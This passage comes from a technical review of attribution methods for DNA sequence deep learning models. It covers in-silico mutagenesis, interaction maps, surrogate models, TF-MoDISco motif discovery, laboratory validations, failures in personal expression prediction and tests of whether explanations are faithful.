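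| EITHER | 1 | 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| BOTH | 1 | 0 | 1, 1 | 2 |
| HALF EACH | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 |

In EITHER, removing one site leaves the output at 1 because the other site remains, so neither gets any credit. In BOTH, removing either site eliminates the whole output, so ISM counts the same output twice. Gradient-times-input gives the same scores for these three inputs, even though it relies on tiny changes and ISM removes a site completely. A larger change doesn't account for redundancy if it still affects only one site.

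ISM has one advantage over DeepLIFT here. DeepLIFT gives all three functions the scores (0.5, 0.5), while ISM gives each a different pair. ISM's scores correctly describe the effect of losing one site, which differs between the functions. They are misleading when read as shares of the output. A reader who sees two zeros can't tell EITHER from a function that ignores both sites.

Movva and colleagues chose DeepLIFT partly because of this problem, for a network that predicts the activity of 145-letter regulatory sequences. They give the example of two adjacent motifs of which only one is needed. An accurate network would predict the same activity if either motif were broken, so ISM would miss both. They also chose DeepLIFT because ISM takes more computation.

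Double counting also happens within a single motif. The original GATAA filter outputs 1 on an exact match, and replacing any of the five letters lowers this to 0, so each letter scores 1. The scores add up to 5, although destroying the entire site would lower the output by only 1. Summing the letter heights in an ISM map is therefore a poor way to measure how much a motif contributes.

### Changing two letters at once

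The obvious remedy is to mutate features in pairs. Greenside, Shimko and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering epistatic feature interactions from neural network models of regulatory DNA sequences*, define a pairwise ISM score as the gap between the effect of changing two features together and the sum of their separate effects. If s1 and s2 are the drops from removing each feature, and s12 is the drop from removing both, the interaction is

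I = s1 + s2 − s12

with the sign chosen so that cooperation is positive. EITHER gives 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, BOTH gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and HALF EACH gives 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0. Redundancy, cooperation and independence thus get different signs.

Testing mutations in combination requires many more predictions. A 200-letter sequence has 19,900 pairs of positions, and each pair has 3 × 3 = 9 double substitutions, so a complete pairwise analysis needs 179,100 double mutants as well as the 600 single ones. Mutating three letters at a time would take more than 35 million predictions, but pairs aren't always enough. If a sequence contains three copies of a motif and one is enough to produce the same output, breaking any two changes nothing, so all the single effects and pairwise interactions are zero.

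Pairwise scores also depend on the scale of the output. Suppose a model's logit is −2 with neither of two sites, 2 with one and 6 with both. On the logit scale, each site adds 4 regardless of the other, so the interaction is zero. The corresponding probabilities are about 0.119, 0.881 and 0.998. Removing one site lowers the probability by 0.117 and removing both lowers it by 0.878, which gives an interaction of −0.645. This interaction comes entirely from the final sigmoid, but a reader would take it as evidence that the sites are redundant. Nagai and colleagues warn that apparent interactions need care for reasons like this, and point to statistical tests and mathematical conventions for separating additive effects from interactions.

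Second-order gradients, which measure how one input's slope changes as another input changes, are a faster way to look for interactions. But they can miss interactions in ReLU networks, because such a network is made of flat pieces joined at creases, and the slopes don't change within a piece. At (1, 1), the second-order gradients of EITHER and BOTH are zero, so the method misses the interaction in each.

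### Recomputing the map after each mutation

Greenside and colleagues proposed Deep Feature Interaction Maps (DFIM), a method that needs less computation and combines ISM with a backward-pass method such as DeepLIFT. DFIM mutates one feature, called the source, and computes a new attribution map. Every other feature is a target, and its interaction score is its attribution score before the mutation minus its attribution score after.

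In BOTH, DeepLIFT initially gives each site a score of 0.5. Removing the first site lowers the output to its reference value and the second site's score to 0, so the interaction score is 0.5. In EITHER, the second site accounts for the whole output once the first is removed, so its score rises from 0.5 to 1 and the interaction score is −0.5. In HALF EACH, the second site scores 0.5 with or without the first, so the interaction score is 0.

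One backward pass shows how a single mutation affects the scores of all the other letters. Mapping all pairwise interactions in a 200-letter sequence therefore takes about 601 attribution maps instead of predictions for 179,100 double mutants. With DeepLIFT and 20 shuffled references, each map requires 20 comparisons. Mutating one letter can also change a second letter's score more than mutating the second changes the first's, whereas pairwise ISM gives a single number for both directions.

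Greenside and colleagues tested the method on a known interaction by generating 60,000 random sequences of 200 letters. A third contained motifs for the protein ELF1, a third for SIX5, and a third for both. They added motifs for two other proteins at random as decoys. A small network learned to recognise the sequences with both ELF1 and SIX5, with 100% accuracy on sequences it hadn't seen. Only the ELF1–SIX5 pairs received high interaction scores, whether the method used DeepLIFT or gradients. The test was easy because the task depended only on those two motifs, but it shows that the method can separate a real partner from a motif that merely appears in the same sequence.

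They then applied DFIM to a network trained on measured binding of GATA1, GATA2 and TAL1. GATA1 and TAL1 motifs interacted most strongly when they were less than 20 letters apart, but some pairs interacted strongly up to 70 letters apart.

DFIM assumes that the attribution method is reliable on both the original sequence and the mutant. Greenside and colleagues acknowledge that any weakness in the method carries over to the interaction scores, and they recommend using more than one method. They also interpret only sequences that the model predicts correctly. When the source was a whole motif, they replaced it with average letter frequencies, because testing every single-letter mutation would have taken too long for long motifs. This gave the network a blend of letters that occurs in no real sequence, a problem that single-letter ISM avoids.

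### Implanting motifs in random sequences

ISM removes features from a sequence that works. Koo and colleagues' method, global importance analysis, adds a pattern to sequences that lack it. They generate N background sequences x1 to xN, run the model on each with and without the pattern, and average the differences:

importance = (1/N) × Σ [f(xn with pattern) − f(xn)]

Averaging over many backgrounds cancels most of the effects specific to any one of them. The result is the effect of the whole pattern, so there is no need to add up scores for its letters.

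Adding one site to an empty input reverses the ISM results for the toy functions. It raises the output of EITHER from 0 to 1 but has no effect on BOTH. Removal tests whether a feature is necessary, and insertion tests whether it is sufficient. For two interchangeable sites, the Shapley value is the average of the two results, which is 0.5 for both functions.

Koo and colleagues used the method on a network trained to predict how strongly a protein called RBFOX1 binds short pieces of RNA. RNA is written with U in place of T, and the protein's known motif is UGCAUG. In the ISM maps, one sequence with high predicted binding had a perfect motif, but another had only several imperfect ones, which suggested that the network was adding up weak sites. To test this, they placed one, two and then three copies of the motif in 1,000 random sequences of 41 letters. Each copy raised the prediction by about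 the same amount. Copies of a weaker motif with two wrong letters also had effects similar to one another. Two copies placed very close together had less effect, as would happen if two protein molecules got in each other's way. Extra sites were therefore not redundant in this network, and single mutations would reveal each of them.

The backgrounds can also test whether context matters. The protein VTS1 prefers its motif in the loop of a hairpin, which forms when a strand of RNA folds back and pairs with itself. Koo and colleagues built sequences that could form hairpins and put the motif either in the loop or in the paired stem. The network predicted stronger binding for the loop, although its input was only letters, with no information about folding. ISM had shown only scattered, noisy-looking scores beside the motif.

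The researcher has to know what to implant. Koo and colleagues avoided this problem for short motifs by trying all 4,096 six-letter patterns, of which UGCAUG ranked first. That approach doesn't extend to long motifs or to combinations. A motif that works only with a partner would also appear to have no effect unless the researcher implanted the partner too.

The other assumption is the choice of background, which serves much the same purpose as the reference in DeepLIFT. Koo and colleagues tried seven kinds of background, including shuffled sequences and real sequences with different levels of binding, and got consistent results. They note that their training data came from an experiment that used deliberately diverse RNA, so almost any random background would have resembled it. The choice of background may matter more for a network trained on natural DNA.

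### Fitting a simpler model to the predictions

A researcher can also change many letters at random, rather than removing or adding one chosen feature, and use statistics to work out which changes mattered. *Interpreting cis-regulatory mechanisms from genomic deep neural networks using surrogate models* (Seitz, McCandlish and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of this called SQUID. It generates a large library of mutated copies of one sequence, runs the network on all of them, and fits a simpler model, called a surrogate, to the predictions. The surrogate's parameters serve as the explanation. In tests on binding sites for the protein AP-1, Seitz and colleagues used libraries of 100,000 sequences when varying the mutation rate, and a mutation rate of 10% when varying the library size.

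Random libraries can reveal redundancy because some copies have several broken sites. At a mutation rate of 10%, a five-letter site survives intact in 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the copies. If any change breaks a site, two separate sites are both broken in about 17% of the copies, and a surrogate with one additive score per site would give 0.41 to each site in EITHER, which previously scored zero, and 0.59 to each in BOTH. Each score is the effect of one site averaged over all the copies, whether the other site is intact or broken.

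The scores depend on the mutation rate. At a very low rate, the other site is nearly always intact, so the scores approach the ISM values of 0 for EITHER and 1 for BOTH. At a very high rate, the other site is nearly always broken, so the scores approach the insertion values of 1 for EITHER and 0 for BOTH. A surrogate describes the network in one region of possible sequences, and the user sets the size of that region by choosing the mutation rate.

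The user must also choose the surrogate's form. The surrogates in the AP-1 tests added up the letters' effects and passed the sum through a fitted curve. The curve can account for a distortion like the sigmoid's, so it would remove the false interaction of −0.645 in the probability example. Surrogates can also include terms for pairs of letters, but covering all pairs in a 200-letter sequence adds 179,100 parameters. That is more than the number of sequences in a library of 100,000, so the user must restrict the pairs or make further assumptions. Even without pairs, explaining a sequence with a surrogate takes far more predictions than ISM, and Nagai and colleagues say the computation required limits such analyses to a few chosen regions.

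A surrogate can also answer a narrower question, such as how competing cut sites affect the predicted use of an existing one. *PoolParty*, a Python toolkit for designing DNA libraries, includes an example of this with SpliceAI, a network that predicts where cells cut and join RNA. The example inserts competing sites of different strengths at different distances from the existing site. Because only strength and distance vary, the surrogate can be very small.

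### Clustering maps from mutated sequences

A single surrogate may average over mutated copies that work in different ways. SEAM, another method Nagai and colleagues describe, also starts with a library of mutated copies, but it computes an attribution map for each copy and groups copies with similar maps. Each group represents a different way the model relies on the sequence, and the mutations common to a group show what causes the switch to that pattern.

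For the toy functions, the library would contain four kinds of input: both sites intact, only the first, only the second, and neither. DeepLIFT's maps of these inputs for EITHER are (0.5, 0.5), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). They form four groups, and each site's score doubles when the other site is lost. For BOTH, the first map is (0.5, 0.5) and the other three are (0, 0), so there are two groups. The maps for HALF EACH also form four groups, but an intact site always scores 0.5. A reader could therefore tell the three functions apart from the groups, even though their maps at (1, 1) are identical.

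In DNA, this kind of analysis can show a few mutations creating a new motif, or one motif taking over when another is disrupted. Unlike global importance analysis, it doesn't require anyone to specify the motifs in advance. But a library of 100,000 copies requires 100,000 attribution maps, and the groups depend on the attribution method, the mutation rate and the rule for grouping similar maps. If the attribution method misses a feature in every copy, clustering can't recover it.

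### How far the mutants are from natural DNA

The methods that reveal the most about interactions also use inputs that least resemble the network's training sequences. In a 200-letter sequence, ISM changes one letter at a time, pairwise ISM changes two, and a SQUID library with a 10% mutation rate changes about 20. Global importance analysis can replace everything except the implanted motif. Nagai and colleagues describe this as a continuum from single variants through rearranged motifs to fully artificial sequences, with inputs increasingly unlike the training data.

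The results still accurately describe the model's outputs for those inputs, but they may mislead someone who uses them to explain a prediction for natural DNA or to learn about a cell. A network may have learned nothing about sequences with 20 scattered mutations, so its output for one could reflect accidents of training. Repeating the analysis with other backgrounds or mutation rates can expose a result that depends on those choices, but it won't reveal an error the network makes consistently.

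Single-letter ISM is affected least by this problem, but it is still affected. Nagai and colleagues point out that most sequence models learn from measurements matched to one reference genome, which contains a single version of each site. Nearly all of the 600 mutants in a typical ISM run are therefore absent from the network's training data, and it may predict them poorly even if it predicts unmutated DNA accurately. The most direct check is to compare ISM with laboratory mutagenesis of the same sequence.

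## What the scores have shown about sequence models and about biology

Several research groups have edited DNA in living cells to test hypotheses suggested by attribution scores. Most first had to condense thousands of attribution maps into a short list of motifs, since each map explains only one prediction.

### How TF-MoDISco turns maps into motifs

Individual filters often match only fragments of a motif, as *Basset*'s did for CTCF, but attribution scores combine the effects of all the filters. Shrikumar and colleagues wrote TF-MoDISco to exploit this by looking for high-scoring stretches that recur across many maps. The program works in four stages:

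1. It adds up the scores in a short window at every position and compares the totals with those from shuffled sequences or a fitted noise curve. It takes the window with the largest total, extends it on both sides to form a "seqlet", discards other windows that overlap it by more than half, and repeats.
2. It compares the seqlets with each other. A quick comparison of all pairs uses the short letter patterns they contain, and a slower one then compares the scores of each seqlet with those of its 500 nearest neighbours, trying different alignments and both DNA strands.
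3. It groups seqlets that resemble one another more than they resemble the rest. The user doesn't have to say how many motifs to expect.
4. It aligns the seqlets in each group and averages their scores. The result, called a contribution weight matrix, is a table of how much each letter at each position contributes to the predictions.

The slower comparison needs its own measure of similarity, because scores for single seqlets are noisy and ordinary correlation gives large scores too much weight. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of a stretch with scores (−1, −1, −2, 4, −1, −1, −1). Its correlation with (0, 0, 0, 4, 0, 0, 0), which matches it at one position, is 0.98. Its correlation with (−1, −1, −2, 0, −1, −1, −1), which matches it at six, is only 0.87. They use this measure instead:

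similarity(x, y) = Σ ± min(|xi|, |yi|) / Σ max(|xi|, |yi|)

The sign is positive where the two scores have the same sign and negative where their signs differ. The similarities are then 4/11 and 7/11, so the stretch that matches at six positions ranks higher.

The default settings affect which motifs appear. If fewer than 3% of windows stand out from the noise, the program lowers its threshold until 3% pass, so even poor maps yield seqlets. Later steps remove some of the noise. The program also breaks up any group with fewer than 30 seqlets, so a motif that the network relies on in only a few sequences may be missing from the list.

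### BPNet and the spacing of binding sites

The best-known use of TF-MoDISco is with BPNet, a network described in *Base-resolution models of transcription factor binding reveal soft motif syntax* (Avsec, Weilert and colleagues, 2021). The team measured the binding of four proteins, Oct4, Sox2, Nanog and Klf4, in mouse embryonic stem cells. They used ChIP-nexus, an experiment that locates bound proteins almost to the exact DNA letter, and trained BPNet on the resulting 147,974 regions of 1,000 letters each. For each region, BPNet predicts how much of each protein binds and how the binding is distributed along the sequence.

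On chromosomes left out of training, BPNet located binding about as accurately as a repeat of the experiment did. It predicted the total amount of binding less accurately. Those predictions had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the measurements, compared with 0.94 between repeats. Avsec and colleagues therefore concentrated on the distribution of binding and used DeepLIFT to score each letter's contribution to it.

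TF-MoDISco found 51 motifs in these scores. Eighteen were more than 40 letters long, and most of those came from retrotransposons, stretches of DNA that have copied themselves around the genome. The copies are nearly identical, so a motif based on letter frequencies shows one long block. The contribution weight matrices showed which short parts of the block affected the predicted binding. The other 33 motifs included those of Zic3 and Esrrb, two proteins whose binding hadn't been in the training data. Avsec and colleagues then measured the binding of both proteins and confirmed the motifs.

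The scores also contained a clue about spacing. Around Nanog motifs, the average contribution rose and fell about every 10.5 letters, which is roughly one turn of the DNA double helix. To measure how motifs affect each other, Avsec and colleagues placed one motif in random sequences, added a second at various distances, and recorded the change in predicted binding at the first. They also replaced motifs in real sequences with random letters. Both analyses gave similar rules:

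- A Sox2 motif or another Nanog motif increases Nanog binding, mostly within 35 letters, and the effect rises and falls with the turns of the helix.
- A Nanog motif does not increase Sox2 binding.
- A combined Oct4–Sox2 motif increases the binding of Sox2, Nanog and, to a lesser extent, Klf4 at distances of up to about 150 letters. Their motifs do little for Oct4 in return.

The 150-letter distance is about the length of DNA in a nucleosome, the protein spool that cells wrap their DNA around. This suggests that Oct4 and Sox2 help other proteins by opening up wrapped DNA. Avsec and colleagues needed the motif insertions and deletions to establish the direction of these effects, because an attribution map gives each letter only a single score.

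The distances between Nanog motifs in the mouse genome showed the same 10.5-letter preference, and measured Nanog binding was higher at the preferred distances. These checks weren't fully independent of the model, because its scores had been used to locate the motifs.

To test BPNet's predictions in the laboratory, the researchers chose a region with a Sox2 motif, a Nanog motif and periodic Nanog binding. They used CRISPR gene editing to change two letters in one motif or the other, then measured binding in three separately derived cell lines per edit. Breaking the Sox2 motif abolished Sox2 binding there and also reduced Nanog binding across the region. Breaking the Nanog motif left Sox2 binding unchanged but weakened the surrounding periodic Nanog binding. BPNet had predicted all of this, including the one-way effect, which searching for motifs that often occur together would not reveal.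 But the test covered only one region, chosen because it showed the pattern clearly, so it can't show how often BPNet is right elsewhere.

### ChromBPNet and identical sites with different effects

*ChromBPNet* (2025) describes a related network that predicts how accessible DNA is to proteins. In five human cell lines, TF-MoDISco condensed the network's scores into lists of 41 to 60 motifs per line. Each list combined motifs from two sets of scores. Scores for total accessibility gave 26 to 47 motifs, and scores for the distribution of accessibility along the sequence gave 49 to 114.

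*Cooperativity enables widespread role of low-affinity motifs in chromatin accessibility* (Weilert, Brennan and colleagues, 2026) applied ChromBPNet to mouse embryonic stem cells to find weak motifs. These differ from the ideal pattern by several letters, so a conventional search for letter patterns returns too many false matches. The study computed scores with DeepSHAP and used the resulting motifs to scan about 155,000 regions. The Oct4–Sox2 sites it found generally showed measured binding, even though the accessibility model was not trained on binding data. Among sites found only by the conventional search, even the 5,000 best matches showed almost no binding.

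The predicted effect of strong Oct4–Sox2 motifs was about 35% larger in their own genomic surroundings than in random DNA, while that of weak ones was about three times as large as in random DNA. In the model, most of the difference came from cooperation with nearby motifs.

CRISPR edits supported this in two regions. Near the gene *Btbd11*, changing two letters in a weak Oct4–Sox2 motif significantly reduced accessibility, although the motif had five mismatches in 15 letters. Breaking this motif and a nearby Sox2 motif together reduced accessibility by more than the sum of their separate effects. Near *Akr1cl*, two Sox2 motifs had the same letters, but the model predicted that the one closer to other motifs mattered more. Breaking that copy reduced accessibility more than threefold, while breaking the other had a slight effect.

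The *Akr1cl* result is good evidence that scores can add information to a motif search, which would treat the two copies alike. In both regions, the measured effects had the predicted direction but differed slightly in size from the predictions. Avsec and colleagues had already edited the *Btbd11* region, so the two studies together tested only two regions.

A blank stretch in an attribution map is weak evidence that the DNA there does nothing, because the network may never have learned the motif. *Refining sequence-to-activity models by increasing model resolution* (2026) compares AI-TAC, a model of DNA accessibility in immune cells, with a more detailed version called bpAI-TAC. In 1,082 sequences, DeepLIFT consistently showed clear motifs for bpAI-TAC that were partly or wholly missing for AI-TAC. Twenty-three groups of motifs were significantly more common in the bpAI-TAC maps. These were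 sequences that bpAI-TAC had predicted better, so the usual difference is probably smaller.

### Comparisons with measured mutations

CRISPR edits test a few sites at a time, but *Sequence–activity mapping and model-guided engineering of the phenol-responsive DmpR–Po σ54 promoter* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared ISM with measurements from thousands of sequences. The study looked at a promoter, the stretch of DNA where a cell starts reading a gene. This promoter switches on in bacteria when the protein DmpR detects the pollutant phenol, which makes it useful in sensors.

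They designed about 17,500 versions of the 156-letter promoter, connected each to a gene for a fluorescent protein, and sorted the bacteria into four groups by brightness. They scored each version's activity from 1 to 4, based on how its cells were distributed among the groups. After quality checks, 11,940 versions remained. Xu and colleagues trained two kinds of network on 70% of them and averaged their predictions. On versions held out for testing, the predicted and measured activities had a rank correlation of 0.928.

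The ISM analysis covered every single-letter change in 1,000 sequences, a total of 468,000 mutants. The rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.843 for 264 substitutions in the region where DmpR binds, and 0.675 for 78 substitutions in IHF2, a region where another protein bends the DNA.

These are high correlations, but the design of the library makes them easier to achieve:

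- The measured effect of a letter was its enrichment in the brightest group minus its enrichment in the dimmest. This averages over all the versions with that letter, so it isn't a comparison of two sequences that differ only there.
- The measurements came from the same library that provided the training data. Agreement shows that the networks had captured its main patterns, but it doesn't test them on a different promoter.
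- Most of the variation in the library was in these two regions. DeepSHAP also gave them high scores, but Xu and colleagues decline to call this an independent discovery of the regions' importance. Letters that tended to occur together in the designs may also have shared credit.

A plausible biological explanation for the lower correlation in IHF2 is that the effects of its letters depend more on the surrounding sequence. In the DmpR-binding region, 82 of the 94 letters that could be compared had effects in the same direction whether or not the other region was also mutated, but in IHF2 only 20 of 32 did. An average describes such context-dependent effects poorly, and both the model and the measurement become less reliable.

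Xu and colleagues also built 24 promoters individually. The rank correlation between predicted and measured activity was 0.797, but only 0.650 without four badly damaged promoters, which were easy to rank. Six of the 24 were edited versions of others in the set. In three, they replaced letters with high positive attribution scores to reduce activity, and activity fell each time. In the other three, they made edits that the model predicted would increase activity. One edit raised it by about 47%, one raised it by about 6%, and one lowered it. Random guessing would get at least five of six directions right about 11% of the time, so this is only weak evidence that the model can predict the direction of an edit's effect.

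### Several attribution methods on one binding problem

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sequence-based modeling of low-affinity transcription factor–DNA binding through deep learning*, asked which attribution method scores a binding site most consistently. They used measurements of how strongly eight pairs of fruit fly proteins bind 14-letter DNA sequences in a test tube. For the pair Exd–Ubx, the best site is TGATTTAT, so a good method should give all eight letters high scores.

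In one study, researchers trained networks with different settings, such as learning rates, and kept three with almost equal accuracy (R² between 0.980 and 0.985). Gradient-times-input, DeepLIFT and an older gradient method called DeconvNet sometimes gave negative scores to TG or TA within the binding site, depending on the settings. In-silico mutagenesis (ISM) highlighted the whole site every time. In a larger comparison on 105 strongly bound sequences containing TGATTTAT, ISM maps also varied less between networks than maps from gradient-times-input or SHAP, a family of methods based on Shapley values.

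Some of the variation between gradient maps may come from slopes in directions that don't correspond to any possible change in a DNA sequence, and these slopes don't affect ISM. Consistent maps aren't necessarily accurate, though, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that networks trained with different settings may work differently inside, in which case their maps should differ. They also had to run DeepLIFT on a different network from the other methods, so its result isn't directly comparable.

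Their version of ISM also multiplies each change in predicted binding by the larger of the two predictions, so a fall from 0.9 to 0.8 scores −0.09, while a fall from 0.2 to 0.1 scores −0.02. This keeps the map free of noise from sequences that barely bind, but it also shrinks the scores of weak sites, which were the study's main interest.

The weak sites they examined were in an enhancer, a stretch of DNA that raises a gene's activity from a distance. Earlier experiments had shown that Exd–Ubx binds three weak sites in this enhancer, and that replacing them with stronger ones lets other protein pairs bind too. The ISM map of the natural enhancer favoured Exd–Ubx over the other pairs that Wang and colleagues tested. When they replaced the weak sites with stronger ones, the network predicted more binding by one of those pairs, Exd–Scr, as in the experiments. They caution that ISM may miss sites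 in longer DNA if one site can compensate for another, as in the toy function EITHER.

### Wrong directions in personal genomes

The successes so far mostly concern binding, accessibility or a short promoter. Predicting how a person's genetic variants change the activity of their genes is harder, and in 2023 two studies found that leading models often got the direction of the change wrong.

Developers had usually tested such models by comparing genes within one reference genome. A model can do very well on that test and still be wrong about how people differ. Suppose three genes have activities of 2, 5 and 9 in most people, and a variant near each raises its activity by 0.5. A model predicts the usual activities correctly but predicts that each variant lowers activity by 0.5. The correlation between prediction and measurement is −1 within each gene, but 0.985 over all six values, with and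 without the variants, because the differences between genes are much larger than the differences between people.

In *Benchmarking of deep neural networks for predicting personal gene expression*, Sasse, Ng and colleagues (2023) directly tested how well models predict differences in gene activity between people, using the genomes and measured gene activity of 839 people from the ROSMAP ageing study. They found that current methods often failed to predict the direction of a variant's effect, and attributed this to the models not having learned motif rules well enough.

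*Personal transcriptome variation is poorly explained by current genomic deep learning models* (2023) reports the same problem in 421 people from another project, Geuvadis. The four models it covers, Enformer, Basenji2, ExPecto and Xpresso, all had limited success in explaining differences between people. Their predictions changed with relevant variants for only a limited set of genes, and often in the wrong direction. Illness, diet and variants elsewhere in the genome also affect gene activity, so even a perfect sequence model would correlate only modestly with the measurements. But these influences wouldn't systematically reverse the correlation.

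An attribution score can therefore accurately describe the model but not the cell. In the example above, the ISM score for each variant is −0.5, but the effect in the cell is +0.5. A better attribution method could not correct this, because −0.5 is exactly how much the model's prediction changes.

One possible cause is that most models learn from a single reference genome, which has only one version of each region. He, Palamuttam and Danko (2025), in *Training deep learning models on personalized genomic sequences improves variant effect prediction*, found that training on measurements matched to each person's own genome improved predictions of variant effects. The benefit remained after they adapted the models to new cell types and kinds of measurement. They also note that models struggle most with gene activity, partly because it depends on distant enhancers, and do better on local effects.

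Results for gene activity have been less encouraging. Drusinsky, Whalen and Pollard (2026), in *Deep-learning prediction of gene expression from personal genomes*, further trained a model on the genomes and blood measurements of 670 people. The resulting model, Variformer, made better predictions for people who were not in the training data, but not for new genes. Rastogi, Reddy and colleagues (2026) tested the same approach in *Fine-tuning sequence-to-expression models on personal genome and transcriptome data*. Nagai and colleagues, who reviewed work of this kind, conclude that such training improves predictions for the genes and individuals it includes but generalises poorly to other genes or populations.

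They attribute this to how people inherit DNA. Neighbouring variants usually pass from parent to child together, so a model can predict a gene's activity from a variant that doesn't affect it but is inherited with one that does. This would work for new people from the same population, but it wouldn't teach the model a rule that applies to other genes.

The problem was still present in September 2026, when *Disease relevance and replicability of deep learning gene expression prediction* (Zhang, Tasaki and colleagues, 2026) found that the high reported accuracy of several popular models came largely from telling active genes from inactive ones. The models were worse at predicting changes in the activity of genes that were already on, and these changes often matter in disease. Zhang and colleagues describe personalised prediction in that setting as "far from solved".

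### Proposing motifs and choosing variants to test

The evidence supports using attribution scores to propose motifs and to choose which variants to test first, but not to replace the tests, particularly when the question is whether a variant raises or lowers a gene's activity.

Scores are most dependable when a motif recurs in thousands of sequences and other experiments can confirm it. *JASPAR 2026*, an update to a widely used motif database, includes motifs for 240 human transcription factors that its curators found by training BPNet networks and applying DeepLIFT and TF-MoDISco. They checked the motifs against binding experiments done outside living cells. Even a correct motif may not identify the protein that binds it. *Synergistic and antagonistic activities of IRF8 and FOS enhancer pairs* (2025) uses ChromBPNet scores to find motifs in enhancers of a gene involved in immune cell development,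 but warns that related proteins have very similar motifs, so the assignments still need experimental confirmation.

For single variants, scores are more convincing when combined with measurements from the same person. *Mapping functional non-coding variation in individual human genomes* (2026) describes a method that compares the activity of the two copies of a gene within one person. Because both copies are in the same cells, diet or illness can't explain a difference between them. The method links nearby variants to the difference and uses deep learning to find which of them disrupt a motif. In one case, the measurements established the direction of a variant's effect on the activity of the gene *PIK3R5*, and the model's predictions suggested that the variant acts by breaking a motif for the protein OCT2 in a distant enhancer.

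Even an imperfect ranking can save a lot of laboratory work. Xu and colleagues ranked promoter versions that were absent from their first experiment, and highly active versions were 5.5 times as common in the top tenth as in the whole set. In *The evolution of gene regulation in mammalian cerebellum development*, Sarropoulos, Sepp and colleagues (2026) used a sequence model to pick out 12 human regulatory elements that had probably appeared in the last 43 million years. Five increased gene activity in mouse cells. One worked with the human, chimpanzee and bonobo sequences but not with the gorilla's, as the model's predictions and attribution scores had suggested.

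## Tests of whether the scores reflect the model

Suppose a network predicts GATA1 binding from the proportion of Gs and Cs in a sequence, but an attribution map of its prediction shows GATAA in tall letters. The map is plausible, because a biologist would expect the motif to matter, but it isn't faithful. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation represents a model's behaviour for a particular input. A faithful map can look wrong to a biologist if the model has learned the wrong thing.

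For most networks, nobody knows what the correct map is, so tests of faithfulness have to be indirect. Each test can reject a good map or accept a bad one.

### Scrambling the network

If an attribution map reflects what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is erased. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and computed new maps at each step. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which forced the networks to memorise the answers, and compared the resulting maps with those of normally trained networks.

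Plain gradient maps changed substantially, as did those from GradCAM, which scores coarse regions of an image using one of the network's last layers. Guided Backpropagation, a backward pass that discards negative slopes at each ReLU, gave almost the same maps however much of the network was random. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation and GradCAM maps, failed in the same way. The maps from both failing methods closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which finds outlines in an image without using a trained model.

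Gradient-times-input and integrated gradients gave mixed results. A bird in a photograph was still visible in the maps after several blocks of layers had been randomized. The absolute values of the scores stayed correlated with the originals, but the correlation between the signed scores fell to zero almost immediately.

Multiplying by the input explains this. Suppose four pixels have values 0, 0, 1 and 1, and their slopes are 0.5, −0.2, 0.8 and −0.6 in the trained network and −0.3, 0.7, −0.4 and 0.9 in the scrambled one. The absolute values of the slopes have a rank correlation of 0 between the two networks. After multiplication by the input, the scores are (0, 0, 0.8, −0.6) and (0, 0, −0.4, 0.9), and the rank correlation of their absolute values is 0.78. The black pixels, which have value 0, score zero in both maps, so both maps show the shape of the image.

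Adebayo and colleagues expected DeepLIFT to behave similarly but didn't test it. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (2021), Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues tested DeepLIFT without its final multiplication by the difference between the input and the reference. The maps changed when they scrambled the weights, so DeepLIFT's multipliers depend on what the network has learned. They attribute the full method's apparent insensitivity to the multiplication, which carries the image's structure into the map.

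They also found that results for images may not apply to text. In a network that classifies the sentiment of sentences, integrated gradients scores changed after scrambling, whether or not they were multiplied by the input. Each word enters the network as a long list of numbers, and its score is the sum of their contributions, so much of the input's structure cancels out. One-hot DNA should be even less prone to the problem. The entry for the letter present is always 1, so gradient-times-input can't score one position higher than another just because of its input value.

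Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that whether a method passes a sanity check depends on the task. A handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so the maps for a random network and a trained one may both highlight it and look alike, even if the attribution method works. To avoid this, they designed tasks in which only part of the image mattered. In one, each image contained two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation, like plain gradients, highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for the random one.

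Yona and Greenfeld tested only these two methods and showed example maps without measuring their similarity. Still, one clear change is enough to refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation always ignores the model. Yona and Greenfeld suspect that the scrambling test, when done carefully, is too weak to distinguish between existing methods. Passing it is weak evidence of faithfulness, since a program that converted a network's weights into arbitrary scores would also pass.

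### Deleting and restoring features

A deletion test checks the order of the scores by removing features one at a time, highest score first, and recording the model's output after each removal. If the scores are faithful, the output should fall quickly, leaving a small area under the curve of output against features removed. An insertion test starts with every feature removed and restores them in the same order, so a large area is better.

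Deletion tests usually "remove" a letter by replacing it with a neutral symbol such as N. A network that has rarely seen scattered Ns may respond to them unpredictably, so its output could fall because the letter mattered or only because the altered sequence was unfamiliar. The main objection to deletion tests is that they can create such out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike the training data.

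*Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (Niwarthana, Tan and Rajapakse, 2026) tries to measure how much unrealistic combinations of variants affect such tests. The model predicts Parkinson's disease from brain scans and 1,654 genetic variants, using data from 217 people. In one version of the test, the top-ranked variants are reset individually, which can produce combinations that no person carries. Niwarthana and colleagues point out that this favours attribution methods that score variants independently. The other version replaces the altered set of variants with the closest set carried by someone in the data. This favours their own method, cohort-path attribution, which averages gradients along a route through real people's variants.

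| Method | Deletion area, variants reset individually | Deletion area, closest real person |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Plain gradient | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Gradient-times-input | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| In-silico mutagenesis | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Cohort-path attribution | 0.39 | 0.35 |

The methods come in the same order in both columns, which suggests that unrealistic combinations didn't determine the ranking. But using real people as replacements can change many variants besides those being tested, because each person in this study differs from their closest match at an average of 198 variants.

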